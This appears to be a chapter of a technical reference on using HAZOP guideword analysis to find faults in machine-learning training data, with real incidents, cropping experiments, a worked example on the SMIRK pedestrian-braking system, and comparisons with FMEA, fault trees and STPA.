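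| Labels revised too late | Fidelity, too late | "No priority" labels predate the new law | Relabel people waiting at junctions |
| Images removed too early | Lifetime, too early | The age limit deletes the only snow scenes | Exempt rare conditions |
| Images removed too late | Lifetime, too late | Nobody can tell which old images show junctions, so their priority labels stay wrong | Withdraw those labels |
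| Labels released too early | Availability, too early | Training starts before reviewers have corrected the boxes | Release labels only after review |

A HAZOP meeting before approval can find only changes that have already happened or that someone expects. SCSC recognises that data can age because of changes outside the system, and warns that data valid at one time may not be valid for reuse in the same system later. In version 4.0, SCSC requires organisations to maintain its safety principles through all changes, and to have a process for detecting and reviewing those changes. The changes it names are to the system, the data or the use. A new priority law is none of these. The worksheet for the pedestrian detector should therefore list outside events that trigger another review of the rows on age, such as a change in traffic law or a new type of vehicle on sale, and name the person who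 watches for them.

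## What can go wrong in ingestion, preprocessing and augmentation?

The team's own software can also damage data at any step that copies, combines or alters images and labels. A single fault can affect thousands of records in the same way.

### Silent truncation: England's missing Covid-19 results

Ingestion is the step that reads outside data into a team's systems. In autumn 2020, a fault at this step delayed contact tracing for thousands of people with Covid-19 in England. The system contained no learned model, but training data often passes through similar files and scripts.

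Laboratories sent COVID-19 test results to Public Health England, a government agency, as plain text lists. *Excel* (Kelion, 2020), a BBC News report, explains that the agency's software copied these lists into templates in XLS, a spreadsheet format from 1987 that holds about 65,000 rows. Each case took up many rows, so a template had room for only about 1,400 cases, and the software left out the rest. A newer format would have held 16 times as many, which would only have postponed the fault. *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (Public Health England, 2020) put the loss at 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October. Patients still received their own results.

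*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in…* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the fault differently, as a failure to import some data files. A HAZOP team would record a shortened file under "part of" and a missing file under "no". Counting cases before and after the transfer would reveal both faults, while counting files would reveal only the missing file.

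Researchers also disagree about the harm. In *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, Fetzer and Graeber (2021) used differences in how much the fault affected each area to estimate the effect of tracing. They estimated that, relative to cases the system initially missed, proper tracing reduced later infections by 63% and later deaths by 66% over six weeks. An earlier version of their work attributed more than 125,000 infections and 1,500 deaths to the fault.

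Findlater and colleagues instead followed the affected people and their contacts, and found that tracing took three days longer on average. Infected contacts of the original cases infected 7.9% of the people they met outside their households, compared with 5.9% in an unaffected group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly. Individual records are better evidence about the people that tracers identified, but they miss unreported contacts, and there were too few deaths to detect a small difference. The consequences listed in a worksheet can therefore remain uncertain even after the event.

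The same fault in the pedestrian data could be worse than losing images. Suppose a label file has 80,000 rows, one for each box, and the 20,000 night-time boxes come last. An export that stops at 65,536 rows loses 14,464 boxes, all from night scenes. The images are still in the dataset, so training treats 72% of the night-time pedestrians as background, and the detector learns to ignore people in the dark.

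### Values that change their meaning

A value can arrive intact and still be wrong, for example when the receiving software assumes a different unit. SCSC's list of incidents includes the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Software on the ground reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the values as newton-seconds and underestimated the effect by a factor of about 4.5.

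Suppose a supplier of pedestrian images sends distances in feet, and a filter keeps only values from 5 to 60 because the specification covers 5 to 60 metres. The filter keeps people between 1.5 and 18 metres away and discards everyone farther away. Every remaining value is within the permitted range, so a range check after the filter does not detect the error.

Changing the schema (the agreed names and formats of the fields) can have similar effects. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), a robotics developer describes losing four months of medical data after collaborators changed the schema without understanding its context. Poor documentation contributed to the loss. In another project, field staff often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes, and the wildlife researcher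 who needed the data called it useless.

Some models cannot accept empty fields, so teams often fill them with a default value. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a poorly chosen default can change a model's predictions. If software stores a missing time of day as zero, a later step may read it as midnight. Daytime images then count towards the night-time quota, and the coverage report overstates the number of night-time images.

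### Joining and filtering

Joining combines records from different sources, such as images and weather reports. A common kind of join keeps only records with a match in every source. Suppose a team has 10,000 urban images and 5,000 rural ones, and finds a nearby weather station for 98% of the urban images but only 60% of the rural ones. The join keeps 12,800 images, or 85%, but the rural share falls from 33% to 23%.

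A pipeline can also pair records that don't belong together. One practitioner interviewed by Sambasivan and colleagues had to guess what the timestamps on power-plant data meant, and they turned out not to match the satellite data. Suppose the labels in the pedestrian data lag behind the video by 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres in that time, so a box drawn for someone 20 metres ahead ends up on an image in which the person is 17.2 metres away. The box is then about 14% too short.

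Filtering can remove too much as well as too little. It can remove a whole condition, as in the earlier example of a filter that discards dark images, and it can also leave the remaining images unrealistically clean. Sambasivan and colleagues report that models for detecting eye disease, trained on noise-free images, failed in use when specks of dust appeared on the images. A few of their interviewees added noisy images to their training data to make their models more robust.

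### Resizing and the order of steps

Models usually need images of a fixed size. Suppose the car's camera produces images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and preprocessing shrinks them to 640 by 360. Every pedestrian becomes a third as tall, and every bounding box must shrink by the same factor. If the team instead squeezes the image into a square of 640 by 640, people look almost 1.8 times as tall relative to their width. That may not matter if the car resizes its images the same way, but otherwise the detector could perform worse.

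The guidewords "before" and "after" are useful here because two correct steps can give a wrong result in the wrong order. A person's height in pixels is roughly:

h = f · H / d

H is the person's real height, d is the distance, and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, an adult who is 1.7 metres tall appears 30 pixels tall at about 57 metres. The design intent requires a box around everyone at least 30 pixels tall, so a team might write a script that deletes smaller boxes. If the script runs after the images are shrunk to a third of their original width and height, it deletes the box of anyone originally under 90 pixels tall. The same adult is then treated as background when more than 19 metres away.

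Order also matters in splitting and training. Copying images before the split can cause leakage. If the training software reads files in the order they were recorded, it may process all the summer images before the winter ones, and the last images can influence the finished model too much. Shuffling the files prevents this.

### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew is a difference between how data is processed for training and how it is processed in serving, when the finished model runs on new inputs. It often arises because separate teams write the two sets of code. The training code might average neighbouring pixels when it shrinks an image, while faster code in the car keeps only every third pixel. A distant pedestrian's legs could then look broken or disappear.

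Test images normally go through the training version of the preprocessing code, so the test score does not reveal differences between that version and the deployed one. The most direct check is to run the same camera frames through both versions and compare the outputs pixel by pixel, which needs no labels.

In a Google product that collected feedback from app users, one text field had capital letters within words in the training data but only lower-case letters in use, so the model received values that were absent from the training data. Converting the training text to lower case fixed the mismatch and measurably improved the model.

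A difference between training and use can also be deliberate. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) followed a standard recipe, training image classifiers at 176-pixel resolution and testing them at 224. Random cropping makes objects look larger during training, and the higher test resolution partly compensates for this. A HAZOP team should therefore compare each difference with the design intent before calling it a deviation.

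### What a schema can check

Google's engineers found the mismatched letters with a validation system that compares data with a machine-readable schema. For each field, the schema gives the type (such as text or whole number), the minimum share of records that must contain the field, how many values it may hold and which values are allowed. The schema can also limit how much a field's distribution may differ between training and use, or between one batch and the next.

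One simple way to measure that difference is to take the largest gap in the share of any value:

max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of value i in training and qᵢ its share in use. If night scenes make up 25% of the training data and 27% of the data in use, and the rest are day scenes, the result is 0.02. Unlike the statistical tests in the previous section, a fixed limit of 0.05 does not become stricter as the number of images grows. The team still has to choose a limit that matters for safety, and small samples can exceed it by chance.

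While another Google product was moving to a new platform, validation showed that much of its training data had missing features, and the team traced the fault to a bug in the code that generated the data. These are good examples of the faults a schema can catch, but a few successes cannot show how many it misses.

A schema for the pedestrian data could require four coordinates for every box and reject boxes that extend beyond the image, but it could not check whether a box surrounds a person or whether someone labelled "child" is an adult. If software swaps the red and blue channels of an image, the file still passes a check for three channels of the right type. Comparing the training data with the data encountered in use also misses any fault that affects both equally.

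*Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* notes that many data sources do not come with a schema, so someone has to write one. A team could generate it from the first batch, but that may turn existing defects into rules. If the first batch contains no wheelchair users, the schema might allow their absence and flag the first correctly labelled wheelchair user as an error.

### Data cascades

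A fault at one step may become visible only much later, in someone else's work. Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascades" for compounding events in which data problems cause harmful effects downstream. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on subjects such as cancer detection, landslides and road safety. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more. The table gives the four main types.

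| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a changing physical world | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | A model predicts poaching in the wrong places because its data omits most attacks |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | Health workers gain nothing from collecting better data |
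| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Missing details force a team to discard a dataset |

Cascades that began in the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years. Practitioners usually noticed a cascade through the whole system's performance. They found documentation faults mostly by chance while reviewing records by hand. In one ocean project, a field note about the time of a lunch break helped the team diagnose a fault and save much of its data.

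These percentages describe people who agreed to be interviewed about data in high-stakes projects, many of whom the researchers found through personal and professional contacts, so they do not show that 92% of AI projects have cascades. Many of the reported problems also began outside the software pipeline. The interviews are better evidence of how late people discover data faults. They suggest that a HAZOP worksheet should name the step where each deviation would first become visible and who could notice it.

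### Augmentation that makes a label false

An augmented image is labelled correctly only if the change leaves its label true or the software updates the label to match. For example, when software flips an image W pixels wide from left to right, a box that ran from x₁ to x₂ must now run from W − x₂ to W − x₁. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a person's box that runs from 300 to 360 must move to 1,560 to 1,620. If the software flips the image but not the box, the box surrounds empty road and the person has no box.

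Flipping an image horizontally changes the correct value of some labels as well as their position. For example, if annotators record which way each pedestrian is walking, the software must swap "left" and "right", while labels such as "adult" stay the same.

Cropping can remove the object that a label describes. Random resized cropping takes a random share of the image, often between 8% and 100%, and resizes it to a standard size. If every share in that range is equally likely, about 18% of crops cover less than a quarter of the image. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a photograph labelled "academic gown" in which the crop shows only the mortarboard, the flat hat that graduates wear. The crop keeps the original label, so the model learns to label a mortarboard as an academic gown.

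A small crop from a photograph of a car may contain only a wheel but keep the label "car", and the model then tends to classify wheels as cars. Every original label was correct, so checking the stored dataset would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires looking at the images as they enter training.

### Higher average accuracy, lower accuracy for some classes

Random cropping usually improves a model's average accuracy despite these false labels, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun added random crops to a model's initial training on ImageNet, then used the model on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Its accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compared random crops with a fixed central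 crop on ImageNet. Random crops reduced accuracy on 12.3% of classes on average, and accuracy on "cassette player" fell by 22 percentage points. The classes that lost accuracy had no obvious pattern.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a pattern by examining which wrong answers became more common. Of the confusions affecting the worst-hit classes, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between things that often appear together, and 16% were between classes that mean almost the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. They then compared four ways of cropping the training images, with these accuracies:

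| Cropping during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: crops cover at least 8% of the image | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild: crops cover at least 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| Strong, but no random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Strong, but adjusted for 50 classes that the model wrongly predicted more often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

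Balestriero and colleagues had already tried the remedy in the third row, but it made the harmed classes worse. Leaving the wheel images uncropped does not help if crops of cars still look like wheels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the cropping of classes such as "car". This recovered almost half the difference between strong and mild crops for the harmed classes and barely changed the overall average.

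Part of the apparent harm came from the test labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one label. When the researchers accepted any suitable label, the fall in accuracy for the 50 classes shrank from about 5 percentage points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Choosing the classes with the largest falls also tends to exaggerate the harm, because some of those falls are due to chance. The remaining losses still matter if one of the affected classes is important for safety.

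A pedestrian detector that also recognises cyclists could have a similar fault. Cropping may remove the bicycle from an image and leave only the rider's head and shoulders, still labelled "cyclist". The detector could then start calling pedestrians cyclists, which would be harmful if the car predicts that cyclists will move out of its path sooner than pedestrians. Cropping cyclists less might fix this, even though the errors appear among pedestrians. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend looking for such effects by training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' missed and false detections for each class.

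### Do guidewords fit a process better than a dataset?

A processing step has an input and an output, which gives several guidewords a clearer baseline than they have for a finished dataset. "Less" can mean fewer records than entered the step, even if nobody has decided how many night scenes the road requires. For any step that should only keep or reject records, the following must hold:

records in = records out + recorded rejections

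A team can apply the same check to each group, such as night-time pedestrians. The check would have revealed the missing Covid-19 cases on the first day.

Qi and colleagues' study of an underwater vehicle shows how a well-defined flow helps. One node is the transmission of data from the camera to the classifier. The deviation "no action" has a clear cause, the sensor sending no data, and one consequence is that the vehicle follows an erratic path. The worksheet separates brief losses from permanent ones and suggests checking for blank images. This entry is much more useful than the one for incomplete data cleaning.

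The fit varies from step to step, as these examples for the pedestrian detector show.

| Node | Guideword and parameter | Check against the input | What the check cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Part of, label file | Count the boxes before and after | Whether the supplier's boxes are right |
| Joining | Other than, matching time | Overlay the labels on the video | Whether the remaining mixture suits the road |
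| Filtering | More, rejected images | Count rejections by lighting condition | How many dark images are too poor to use |
| Resizing | Before, removal of small boxes | Compare the boxes that survive each order | Whether 30 pixels is the right limit |
| Splitting | As well as, drives in the test set | Search both sets for the same drive | Whether the test set covers every condition |
| Augmentation | Less, visible part of a person | Measure how much of each person remains | How much must remain for safe detection |

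Guidewords fit augmentation least well because augmentation is supposed to change the data. In the ImageNet experiments, the cropping software followed its settings, so comparing its output with those settings would have found no deviation. The team also needs a design intent for the altered images, such as a rule that every crop must keep at least 30% of a labelled person. The guideword "less" then has a clear meaning again, but only an experiment with the trained detector can show whether 30% is enough.

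## What does a guideword analysis of one dataset look like?

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes automatically for pedestrians in a driving simulator. It makes a good example because its developers published the code, the images and a safety case for the learned component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the data requirements, how the team generated the data and how the system performed. RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for the project, forbids the use of SMIRK in real vehicles.

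### The system and its data

SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second model, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. The car brakes if the object passes this check and satisfies a few simple rules. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" (braking for something else). The driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract ghost braking.

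The operating domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The simulator supplied eight human figures, and each one performs the same 616 movements at different speeds, angles and distances. That makes 4,928 scenarios, with about 110 images of the pedestrian in each. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes that should not trigger braking. The team put each figure and shape into only one of three sets:

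| Set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The download page, AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, also offers 104 later sequences with several pedestrians, which fall outside the original operating domain.

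The 20 data requirements fall under the four AMLAS headings, with seven for relevance, seven for completeness, three for balance and three for accuracy. For example, the images must cover distances from 10 to 100 metres, all types of pedestrian in the operating domain and "different levels of occlusion". Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension.

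The settings used to generate the images deviate from one of these requirements. The images must show pedestrians at every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, but the slowest figure moves at 1 metre per second. Borg and colleagues cite the variety of box shapes as evidence that the data meets this requirement, but while box shapes can show that arms and legs move, they can't show that anyone stands still.

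### Reported results

The team tested the detector on 208,884 verification images, with and without the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres: at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres, relative to the number of images: at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss within 80 metres: at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

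Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete component meets every requirement. However, they compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows only 1%.

The average miss rate also hides a high miss rate for one pedestrian figure, the construction worker. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were images of him. He appears in about 29,000 images within that distance, so the system missed him in about 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The anomaly detector probably rejects him as unfamiliar because the development data contains no construction workers. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether.

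The team also simulated 25 drives towards a pedestrian. The car braked at the first opportunity every time, including in all four drives with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. The car never braked in the 13 drives towards a shape.

### From 440 pairs to 40

A HAZOP of this data could use five nodes: image generation, labelling, splitting, resizing and augmentation. With eight parameters and the 11 guidewords in the IEC standard, the team would have 5 × 8 × 11 = 440 questions. At five minutes each, the questions would take about 37 hours. One more node would add 88 questions, and one more parameter would add 55.

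The analyst can drop many of these questions because the node cannot change the parameter. For example, splitting moves whole images between sets, so it cannot make a box too small. Only 17 of the 40 combinations of node and parameter remain, which leaves 187 questions. The analyst can also drop questions where the guideword has no clear meaning, as with "reverse age". That leaves 40 questions, or less than three and a half hours of work.

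| Parameter | Nodes that can change it | Guidewords with a clear meaning | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered | Generation, splitting | No, less, part of, as well as | 8 |
| Proportions | Generation, splitting | Less, more | 4 |
| Presence of boxes | Labelling, augmentation | No, as well as | 4 |
| Size and position of boxes | Labelling, resizing, augmentation | Less, more, other than | 9 |
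| Similarity between images | Generation, splitting, augmentation | More | 3 |
| Age | Generation | Early, late | 2 |
| Image size | Generation, resizing | Less, more, other than | 6 |
| Visible part of a pedestrian | Generation, augmentation | No, less | 4 |

The team can defend both cuts because a reviewer can check them without predicting how the detector will behave. The team can also cut the three questions about image size at the generation step, because SMIRK's automated tests already compare each image's dimensions with the camera's.

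Dropping the labelling questions would be riskier, even though a simulator knows exactly where each pedestrian is. Borg and colleagues show an image in which only part of a person is visible and the box is much too tall, probably because of a single stray pixel below the arm. The box still meets the accuracy requirements because it is the smallest one that contains every pixel of the pedestrian.

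The number of questions can grow further. "Conditions covered" combines at least five things that vary in SMIRK: appearance, speed, angle, distance and direction. Treating each as a separate parameter turns eight questions into 40. Applying "part of" to every pair of conditions, such as children at long distances, adds another 20.

The team faced a similar problem when choosing its simulated drives. There were 2,430 possible pedestrian drives, and the team used software to select 25 that were supposed to include every pair of conditions. But six pedestrian figures and five angles make 30 pairs, so 25 drives cannot include them all. Only one of the 25 has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it is one of the two that ended in a collision. After any such cut, a team should check which conditions remain.

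### A worksheet for SMIRK

The worksheet below is an illustration made for this reference and is not part of SMIRK's safety case. Its ten rows cover a quarter of the 40 questions. A real team would have to answer the other 30 or record why it dropped them.

| Node | Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Effect on the model | Hazard | Existing check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
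| Generation | Conditions covered | No | No pedestrian stands still | Speeds start at 1 m/s | May miss standing people | Missed pedestrian | Three simulated drives | Add standing pedestrians to every set |
| Splitting | Conditions covered | Part of | No children or construction workers in the development data | Each figure is in only one set | Anomaly detector rejects unfamiliar people | Missed pedestrian | Separate results for each group | Add other children and workers |
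| Generation | Conditions covered | Less | Few people at the edge of the image | The requirement has no number | Misses partly visible people | Late braking | Separate results for this group | Set a minimum count |
| Generation | Proportions | Less | Only 0.23% of development images show a shape | No target share for shapes | Mistakes shapes for people | Ghost braking | Anomaly detector | Train with several shares |
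| Labelling | Size and position of boxes | More | A stray pixel stretches a box | The box must contain every pixel | Little, unless it is common | Unlikely, since the radar measures distance | Manual review of a sample | Flag boxes that one pixel enlarges by over 10% |
| Generation | Similarity between images | More | About 110 similar images per scenario | Ten images a second from a parked car | Unknown | Unknown | Training and validation use different sequences | Retrain on every fifth image and compare |
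| Splitting | Similarity between images | More | All three sets show almost the same scenery | The simulated scenes barely vary | None, but the test may overstate accuracy elsewhere | Undetected misses on other roads | Different figures in each set | Use a different road for verification |
| Generation | Age | Late | Proportions follow accident figures from a 2014 report | No review date | Less accurate for groups that have become more common | Missed pedestrian | None reported | Review after new figures or test rules |
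| Resizing | Image size | Less | A child 80 metres away shrinks from 14 to 12 pixels tall | Software default | Misses distant children | Late braking | Separate results by distance | Specify the size and test it |
| Augmentation | Visible part of a pedestrian | Less | A crop labelled "pedestrian" shows only an arm | No limit on cropping | Mistakes other objects for people | Ghost braking | None reported | Set a minimum visible part |

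The resizing and augmentation rows describe possible deviations, because Borg and colleagues state neither the image size used in training nor any augmentation settings. SMIRK's camera images are 752 pixels wide, while Ultralytics, the company behind the detector's software, uses 640 pixels in test commands for a related model. The pixel heights in the table assume a child 1.2 metres tall and an image reduced to 640 pixels. For both rows, the first action is to write down the intended settings.

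Simulated images can also become out of date. The team chose the proportions of men, women and children to resemble Swedish pedestrian deaths, then raised the share of women for fairness. The pattern of deaths could change, and so could the tests that emergency braking systems have to pass. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues describe in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* how Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, is expanding its assessments from 2026 to reflect real traffic better.

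### A row that ends in a requirement

The requirement for "different levels of occlusion" has no minimum, so two images could satisfy it. SMIRK's open road has nothing that could block the view of a pedestrian, so the team measured occlusion by counting pedestrians whose bounding box touches the edge of the image. The verification data contains 1,031 of these, or 0.5% of the images. The detector alone missed 16% of them, and the system with the anomaly detector missed 22%.

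Another requirement is that the component perform as required in every situation in the operating domain, so the HAZOP team could apply the 7% limit to this group. The team then needs to decide how many examples are enough to test against that limit. Images from the same crossing are too similar to count separately, so suppose the team takes one random image from each of n crossings. If the true miss rate is exactly 7%, the chance of no misses is 0.93ⁿ, by the same reasoning as the earlier formula for missing a condition. This falls below 5% at n = 42.

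A test with 42 crossings and no misses allowed would be too strict, because a detector with a miss rate of only 1% would fail it about a third of the time. Allowing up to three misses requires more crossings. With 109, the chance that a detector at the 7% limit passes is:

Σ C(109, k) · 0.07ᵏ · 0.93¹⁰⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.048, for k from 0 to 3

Here C(109, k) is the number of ways to choose which k crossings have a miss. A detector with a 1% miss rate now passes 98% of the time. The team can therefore write this requirement:

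*The verification data shall contain at least 109 separate crossings in which a pedestrian within 50 metres touches the edge of the image. In one random image from each crossing, the system shall miss no more than three pedestrians.*

A script can check the number of crossings before anyone trains a model. Abbaspour and colleagues give a sample requirement of at least 2,200 frames of real-world test data. Frames are just as easy to count, but at SMIRK's rate, 20 scenarios would supply that many.

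At its reported miss rate of 16%, SMIRK's detector would miss about 17 of the 109 pedestrians and fail the test. These misses may not be dangerous, because a person at the edge of the image is often not yet in the car's path. The team could argue for a looser limit, which would change the number of crossings needed. The calculation gives a minimum number of examples for testing, not for training.

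### A row that cannot be completed without training

The row on ghost braking depends on how many images of shapes the detector needs in training. In the development data, 1.75% of images are empty and 0.23% show a cylinder. The guidance the team followed recommends up to 10% of images without pedestrians, so the combined 1.98% is within range. Borg and colleagues found in experiments that the cylinders were essential for training the detector to distinguish pedestrians from shapes.

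In the internal test, the detector alone made 444 false detections in 105,588 images within 80 metres, mostly on cones and spheres. The limit of 0.1% allows 105, so the number must fall by a factor of 4.2. The worksheet cannot show how many more shapes that would take. Several assumptions fit the result:

| Assumption | Share of shapes needed |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of shape images halves the false detections | About 1% |
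| Quadrupling the number of shape images halves the false detections | About 4% |
| The detector needs different shapes, not more cylinders | No number of cylinders is enough |

To choose between them, the team has to train the detector on different versions of the data. The team could compare four versions, with the current share of cylinders, 1% cylinders, 4% cylinders and 1% mixed shapes. Training on each version three times, 12 runs in total, would help separate the effect of the data from chance. The result still might not carry over to a real road, where the objects are far more varied. Borg and colleagues call it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

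SMIRK relies on the anomaly detector instead. The detector reduced false detections in the internal test from 444 to 13 and rejected every shape, but it also caused most of the failures to detect the construction worker. The safeguard in the ghost-braking row is therefore also part of the cause in the row on missing pedestrian types. Adding shapes or construction workers to the training data could change what the detector accepts, so the team should retest for both hazards after either change.

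## How does guideword analysis of data compare with other methods?

A HAZOP is one of several ways to look for faults in data before they cause harm. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also come from safety engineering, while dataset documentation comes from machine learning. With each method, the analyst starts by looking at something different, which affects what they are likely to overlook.

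| Method | Starts from | Example for the pedestrian detector | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | A guideword and a parameter | Less, number of pedestrians at night | Harm that needs two deviations at once |
| FMEA | A step that could fail | The brightness filter removes too many images | Faults that arise when every step works as designed |
| Fault tree | A hazard | Why might the car not brake for someone at night? | Hazards that nobody has named |
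| STPA | Control and feedback | The recording team receives the night quota too late | Anything outside the diagram |
| Documentation | A list of questions | Which lighting conditions do the images cover? | The consequences of the answers |

### FMEA and the steps of a pipeline

An FMEA lists the steps of a process, the ways each step could fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. The analyst scores severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10, then multiplies them to get a risk priority number:

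RPN = S × O × D

A basic HAZOP has no such ranking, but the ranking can mislead. Suppose an export script might drop the boxes around people at night. The team scores this 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection. Annotators also tend to draw boxes slightly too wide, which the team scores 2 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 6 for detection. Multiplying the scores gives 120 for both problems, although only the missing boxes are likely to lead to a death. The team should therefore also look at severity separately.

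In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA to six filters that remove material such as sensitive records, non-English text and adult images from the training data for a text-to-image model. In six of the 22 failure modes they identified, the filter fails completely; in six it removes too little, in six it removes too much, and in four it does something unintended. These categories closely resemble the guidewords "no", "less", "more" and "other than". In one failure mode, the language filter removes new English words, or words that only some social groups use, so the model may serve artists from those groups badly.

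FMEA is less useful when no step fails. The cropping software in the ImageNet experiments followed its settings, and every step of a pipeline can work correctly on a dataset that never contained a wheelchair user.

### Fault trees and combinations of defects

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. At each level, the analyst asks whether any one cause is enough (an OR gate) or several must occur together (an AND gate).

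Suppose the unwanted event is that a detector passes its final test even though it misses people at night. This requires a weak detector and a test that fails to reveal the weakness. The detector might be weak because the training set has too few night images or because annotators left out boxes at night. The test might fail to reveal the weakness because the test set has too few night images or because test images leaked into the training set. If each of these four defects independently has a 10% chance of occurring, the probability of a weak detector is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and so is the probability of an inadequate test. The probability of the unwanted event is then 0.19², or 3.6%.

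But the defects may share a cause. If the recording cars drove only in office hours, both the training set and the test set lack night images. If that cause has a 10% chance of occurring and replaces the two separate shortages in the calculation, the probability of the unwanted event rises to 10.9%. A HAZOP worksheet normally has one deviation per row, so the team could list all four defects without noticing the combination. Checking every pair would take a lot of work, since the 40 questions left in the SMIRK example would give 780 pairs.

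The percentages here are invented, and a real team would rarely have good estimates of how often data defects occur. The team also has to extend the tree far enough to include those defects. Abbaspour and colleagues used a similar diagram, a cause tree, to show how a latent "learning problem" in their hands-off driving feature could contribute to a collision. To reach the data, a team would have to ask what caused the learning problem. One possible cause is too few images of roads that resemble a motorway.

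### STPA and the people who make the data

STPA starts with the losses people want to avoid. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. For each control action, such as an instruction, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or too short. These prompts also resemble guidewords, but they apply to an action instead of a property of the data. The analyst then looks for reasons someone might act unsafely, such as missing feedback or a mistaken belief about the system. As *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes, STPA does not focus on the likelihood of a risk, so, as with HAZOP, the team has to rank the risks itself.

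For the pedestrian detector, a safety team might set a quota of night images for a recording team to fill. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the recording team receives the quota after its last drive, and whether anyone tells the safety team how many night images the cars have recorded.

*Beyond the ML Model* also applied STPA to the text-to-image filters. The STPA found many of the same faults as the FMEA, including the loss of new English words. It also found that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. The FMEA examined the filters themselves, so it did not find this problem.

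The STPA diagram has to include the people and tools that produce the data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that information about a traditional system in operation may be enough to find the causes of hazards, but a learned model's failures can start in data management or training. An STPA of only the car on the road might trace a missed braking command to the detector, but not back to the detector's data or training.

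### STPA of a clinical data pipeline

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used STPA to examine how a Dutch hospital prepares data for a model that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies. The model is meant to raise an alarm before doctors suspect the illness. It currently runs only for research, and clinicians do not use its predictions.

The analysis lists five hazards, all dataset states that a HAZOP team would call deviations. This table shows the losses the analysts linked to each hazard.

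| State of the dataset | Life or health | Time | Reputation | Privacy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks privacy rules | — | — | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbalanced | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Mislabelled | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes |
| Includes features that exist because doctors suspected sepsis | Yes | — | Yes | — | Yes |
| Too small | — | Yes | — | — | Yes |

The table's links between data states and losses are too coarse to set priorities. The table links "unbalanced" and "mislabelled" to the same losses, and it links all five states to a loss of quality. It does not link a small dataset to loss of life, although a model trained on too few cases could miss sick babies. The links are the analysts' judgements, and the study did not test them by training models on defective data.

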